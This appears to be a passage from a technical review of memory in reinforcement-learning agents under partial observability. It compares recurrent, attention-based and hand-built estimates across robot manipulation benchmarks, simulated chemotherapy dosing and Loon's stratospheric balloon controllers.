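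On seven simulated tasks with a 3D arm, CAMP had an average success rate of 64.3%, compared with 40.9% for the memoryless policy. The gap was largest when the arm had to swap two blocks using a spare location, where CAMP succeeded 86% of the time and the memoryless policy 18%. The memoryless policy did slightly better at finding the one unlocked door out of three, with 54% to CAMP's 50%. The paper's explanation is that searching three doors does not clearly require memory. This is not fully convincing, because CAMP outperformed the memoryless policy when the robot had to find the right one of three holes. The difference on the door task was only two attempts, so it may be due to chance.

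One of the paper's ablations bears directly on recurrent Q-networks, which normally learn what to remember from the same error that trains their actions. Training CAMP's memory and action network together from the start gave only 66% success on the three-goal task, compared with 56% without memory. Training the memory first and then freezing it gave 80%. The full method also kept the memory frozen at first, but then trained both networks together and reached 94%. During that last stage, the memory's error in reconstructing past movements rose from 0.35 to 1.46, even as the robot became more successful. Learning to reconstruct the past seems to have given the LSTM a useful starting point, from which it could discard whatever did not affect the next action.

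### Trials on real robot arms

The same paper tested four tasks on a Franka Emika Panda arm with two cameras, using 100 demonstrations per task. CAMP succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at each of three tasks: pushing a block to three goals, swapping two cans, and wiping two identical plates with two different brushes. The memoryless policy never succeeded at any of them. If the two policies were equally reliable, a gap this large would occur on a given task only about 0.3% of the time. But ten attempts are too few to estimate CAMP's reliability precisely, since 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

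The fourth task was to insert a peg into the only one of three holes that was deep enough. CAMP succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts and the memoryless policy in 5. If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. Guessing would also succeed in 5 of 15 attempts on average, and the paper reports that the memoryless policy succeeded only when its first choice of hole was right.

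The other comparisons are weaker. MemoryVLA, an existing method with a different kind of memory, averaged only 5.7% on the simulated arm tasks and failed every hardware attempt. It used one camera and had no close-up wrist view, so it often could not grasp small objects. The paper acknowledges that this prevents a fair comparison of the two memories.

### Counting, recalling and keeping track

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*, sort hidden information by what the robot must do with it. Their benchmark, HIDE, has 15 simulated tasks in which a robot must count repetitions, recall something it can no longer see, or track which steps it has finished. For example, a robot told to press a button three times sees much the same scene after the second press as after the third. All policies learn by imitation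 from 100 demonstrations per task and are tested 25 times on each.

Recurrence brought only a modest average gain here. OpenVLA-OFT, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, succeeded 13.9% of the time. μVLA, which adds a recurrent memory to a model of this kind, reached 18.1%. Results on individual tasks varied much more than the averages suggest:

| Task | OpenVLA-OFT | μVLA, with recurrent memory |
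|---|---|---|
| Press a button a given number of times | 12% | 60% |
| Search a cabinet | 0% | 40% |
| Change a channel a given number of times | 28% | 4% |
| Stack a given number of blocks | 0% | 0% |

The button and channel tasks both require counting, yet the memory apparently helped with one and hurt with the other. Both models failed completely at stacking blocks, perhaps because they lacked the necessary dexterity, without which remembering the number of blocks stacked would not help.

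Shi and colleagues' own method, SEEK, did much better, averaging 62.9%. SEEK is not recurrent but stores features from past interactions and retrieves them with attention, the mechanism behind Transformers. Its memory has three parts: a window of recent interactions, one older interaction chosen for its similarity to the present view, and a counter that advances whenever the network predicts that a stage of the task is complete. Lengthening the window from zero to six interactions raised the average success rate from 46.7% to 62.9%. On counting tasks, the success rate was 46.4% with no window, slightly lower at 44.2% with a window of two, and 61.6% with a window of six.

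On 18 standard manipulation tasks not designed to need memory, SEEK scored 84.7% and SAM2Act, the memoryless policy SEEK builds on, scored 84.1%. On HIDE, SAM2Act scored 42.7%. As with the block-pushing tasks, memory made a large difference only when the current view left out something important.

What a memory should store may also depend on the task. Shi and colleagues found that storing visual features worked much better than storing the arm's positions and movements (62.9% against 42.5%). CAMP, by contrast, trains its memory to reconstruct movements, although its LSTM also receives images. A robot's past movements can show which goals it has already visited, but not the colour of an object it saw and then covered.

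In trials on a real robot, SEEK averaged 89% over four tasks, compared with 47% for SAM2Act+ and 13% for π0.5, a general-purpose robot model. These results do not isolate the effect of memory, because SAM2Act+ also has a memory and π0.5 differs from SEEK in almost every respect.

### Chemotherapy with a hidden cell count

Partial observability is also common in medicine, where doctors choose treatments without being able to measure everything that matters. Kiram, Youkana and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability*, trained agents to choose drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. Four equations describe how the patient's normal cells, tumour cells, immune cells and drug concentration change over time. At each step the agent receives the reward

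$$r_t = \frac{N_t}{N_0} - \frac{T_t}{T_0} - u_t$$

where $N_t$ and $T_t$ are the numbers of normal and tumour cells, $N_0$ and $T_0$ are their starting values, and $u_t$ is the dose. If the normal cells fall below 70% of their starting value, the treatment ends with a penalty.

In the fully observable version, the agent receives all four quantities. The partially observable version hides the number of normal cells, adds random errors to the other three, and makes the patient's response less predictable.

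The main agents use TD3, an actor-critic method that learns Q-values much as DQN does. A dose can take any value in a range, so TD3 cannot compare every action and instead trains a second network to pick one with a high Q-value. The recurrent version gives each of the two networks its own LSTM and trains on 32-step sequences that start from a zero hidden state. Kiram and colleagues also tested soft actor-critic (SAC), a related memoryless method, and a recurrent version of PPO. These are the average returns over ten seeds, with standard deviations:

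| Agent | Memory | Fully observable | Partially observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | LSTM | 388.8 ± 4.6 | 380.4 ± 12.2 |
| PPO | LSTM | – | 308.4 ± 37.0 |
| TD3 | None | 367.7 ± 7.2 | −49.8 ± 252.2 |
| SAC | None | 348.0 ± 4.4 | −154.1 ± 219.7 |

Recurrent TD3 led memoryless TD3 by 21 points under full observability and by 430 points under partial observability. The 21-point lead is small but real and, as in masked continuous control, cannot come from remembering hidden information. The memoryless agents' very large standard deviations show that their results depended heavily on the random seed.

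The experiment does not show how much of the drop comes from hiding the normal cells, because the noise was added at the same time. There is also a shortcut in the recurrent agent's input. Kiram and colleagues describe its LSTM as receiving past rewards as well as past observations and doses, and rearranging the reward formula gives

$$\frac{N_t}{N_0} = r_t + \frac{T_t}{T_0} + u_t$$

A last reward of 0.2, with the tumour at half its starting size and a dose of 0.1, means the normal cells were at 80% of their starting value. The recurrent agent can therefore work out this hidden value one step late, apart from the error in the tumour measurement. In a clinic, nobody could calculate this reward without first measuring the normal cells.

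Kiram and colleagues did not test a memoryless agent that also received its previous observation, dose and reward, or one with a short frame stack. Either might recover much of the lost performance. They found that training on longer or shorter sequences made little difference in the end, which fits the idea that a few recent steps are enough. Their results show that an agent in this simulation needs more than the current noisy observation, but not that it needs recurrence. All the tests also used the same settings for how the body processes and responds to the drug, although these vary between real patients.

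### Balloons that estimate the wind

One of the most extensive real-world tests of Q-learning under partial observability used no recurrence. Loon, a company that provided internet access from balloons until 2021, worked with Google AI on a controller to keep each balloon within 50 km of a point on the ground. The balloons could not propel themselves sideways, so the controller could only make them rise, descend or stay at the same altitude to catch winds that blew in a useful direction.

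Greaves and Castro (2022) explain in *The Balloon Learning Environment* that a balloon has wind forecasts for every altitude but can measure the true wind only at its own. The forecasts are often wrong, so the most useful information, the wind direction a kilometre above, is usually hidden.

The engineers filled this gap with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts unmeasured values from nearby measured ones and calculates how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose the balloon finds that the forecast for its own altitude is wrong by $e$. If forecast errors typically have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and errors at this altitude and another have a correlation of $\rho$, then for the other altitude

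$$\text{estimate} = \text{forecast} + \rho e, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

For example, suppose the forecast is 8 metres per second at both altitudes, the measured wind is 5, and $\sigma$ is 4. At a nearby altitude with a correlation of 0.8, the estimate becomes 8 − 0.8 × 3 = 5.6, with an uncertainty of 2.4. At a distant altitude with a correlation of 0.1, it becomes 7.7 with an uncertainty of 3.98, so the measurement provides almost no information there. The full method combines many measurements in the same way, including those from earlier in the flight. The controller therefore has a memory, held in the wind estimate rather than in the network.

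The Q-network receives these wind estimates and their uncertainties, along with facts about the balloon such as its battery charge. The planner in *Coastal Navigation* also works from an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The Q-network is feed-forward, with seven layers of 600 units.

Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports on a balloon controller that learned from tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. In July 2019 it flew a real balloon over Peru. A later version flew a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days, totaling nearly 3,000 flight hours. It kept them within range more often than StationSeeker, Loon's hand-designed controller, and used less power. Loon then adopted it for normal operations.

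Osprey, in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, notes that the Pacific test took place where winds at different altitudes often blow in different directions, and that unusual disturbances from higher latitudes probably made the task easier. The controller might do less well elsewhere. The flights compared two ways of using wind estimates, so they show that Q-learning can outperform hand-written rules, but they don't show that a hand-built estimate is better than a learned memory.

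### Adding an LSTM to the balloon controller

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) compared recurrent and feed-forward Q-networks on a public simulator of the same task. The recurrent agent, R2D6, extends R2D2 and has a 512-unit LSTM. The closest feed-forward agent, IQN, has similar layers but no LSTM. After 50,000 episodes of training from scratch, neither matched Perciatelli, the controller from the Pacific flights. Perciatelli had trained for 40 days on Loon's own simulator and then further on the public one.

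Agarwal and colleagues then had each new agent learn to imitate Perciatelli's choices before relying increasingly on its own Q-learning. After this, IQN matched Perciatelli and R2D6 surpassed it. But training Perciatelli for longer, with no recurrence, gave better results than either.

R2D6's lead over IQN may reflect a benefit of memory, but the two agents also used different forms of Q-learning, and each result is an average of only two training runs. Both agents received the wind estimates as input, so much of the useful history was available without an LSTM. The LSTM could add only what the estimates left out, perhaps including how the wind had changed over the past few hours.

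Making better use of the same estimates can matter more than adding memory. In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the Q-network with a planner that simulates the balloon's path over the next 12 hours, adjusts the planned actions to keep the balloon close to its target, follows the plan for 72 minutes and then plans again. The planner and Perciatelli used the same corrected winds. In 10,000 simulated two-day flights, the planner kept the balloon within range 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Perciatelli, a difference of 1.8 hours per day.

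The planner had an advantage because it used the simulator's own equations for the balloon, but it still beat Perciatelli when it used a much cruder model. It needs about 0.13 seconds of computation per step, over 100 times as much as the Q-network, but this hardly matters when each step lasts three minutes. Pasetsky and colleagues argue that research on this task had relied too much on comparisons with simple hand-written rules. They could not determine whether Perciatelli's network cannot represent a better policy or just needed better training. They suggest training the same network to imitate the planner to find out.

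The planner also treats its wind estimates as exact. When Pasetsky and colleagues increased the forecast errors, its lead over Perciatelli shrank, and at about three times the usual error level Perciatelli performed better. A hand-built estimate is therefore risky, at least when a controller relies on it too heavily.

### When to build the estimate by hand

A hand-built estimate is most attractive when engineers know which hidden quantity matters, such as position on a map or wind at a given altitude, and have a reasonable model of how it changes. Such an estimate is also easier to check. If the Gaussian process predicts a wind of 5.6 metres per second at some altitude, the balloon can go there and measure it. An LSTM's hidden state has no physical units, and even using a decoder to find a belief in it can be misleading. Where mistakes have serious consequences, engineers can add protection,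 as Loon did by surrounding its network with a separate safety system.

Training is also simpler, because the replay memory can store the estimate with each step, which lets a feed-forward Q-network train on single steps as DQN does.

Learned memory is more useful when the relevant facts are hard to list in advance or hard to extract from the sensors. For example, recognising from camera images that a robot has opened a drawer and found it empty is harder than storing that fact, and a programmer would have to solve similar recognition problems for every brush, peg and plate the robot might use. CAMP learned to handle several such tasks from demonstrations, without anyone specifying what to store.

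The two approaches can also be combined. R2D6 feeds a hand-built wind estimate into an LSTM. SEEK's designers instead chose what its counter stores, and the network learned when to update it. Adding the counter raised success on HIDE's repetition tasks by 14 percentage points. But training requires demonstrations with every stage labelled, and one missed stage can leave the count wrong for the rest of the attempt.

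The chemotherapy task would be a good place to compare the approaches. The simulator's equations are known, and the number of normal cells affects how fast the tumour grows, so a filter could estimate the hidden count from the tumour measurements and past doses. A memoryless agent with that estimate would be a much stronger baseline for the LSTM than one with only the current noisy readings. The comparison would be even more informative if drug response varied between simulated patients. The filter would then have to estimate each patient's response as well as the cell count, while an LSTM trained on many patients might learn to adapt to each one during treatment.
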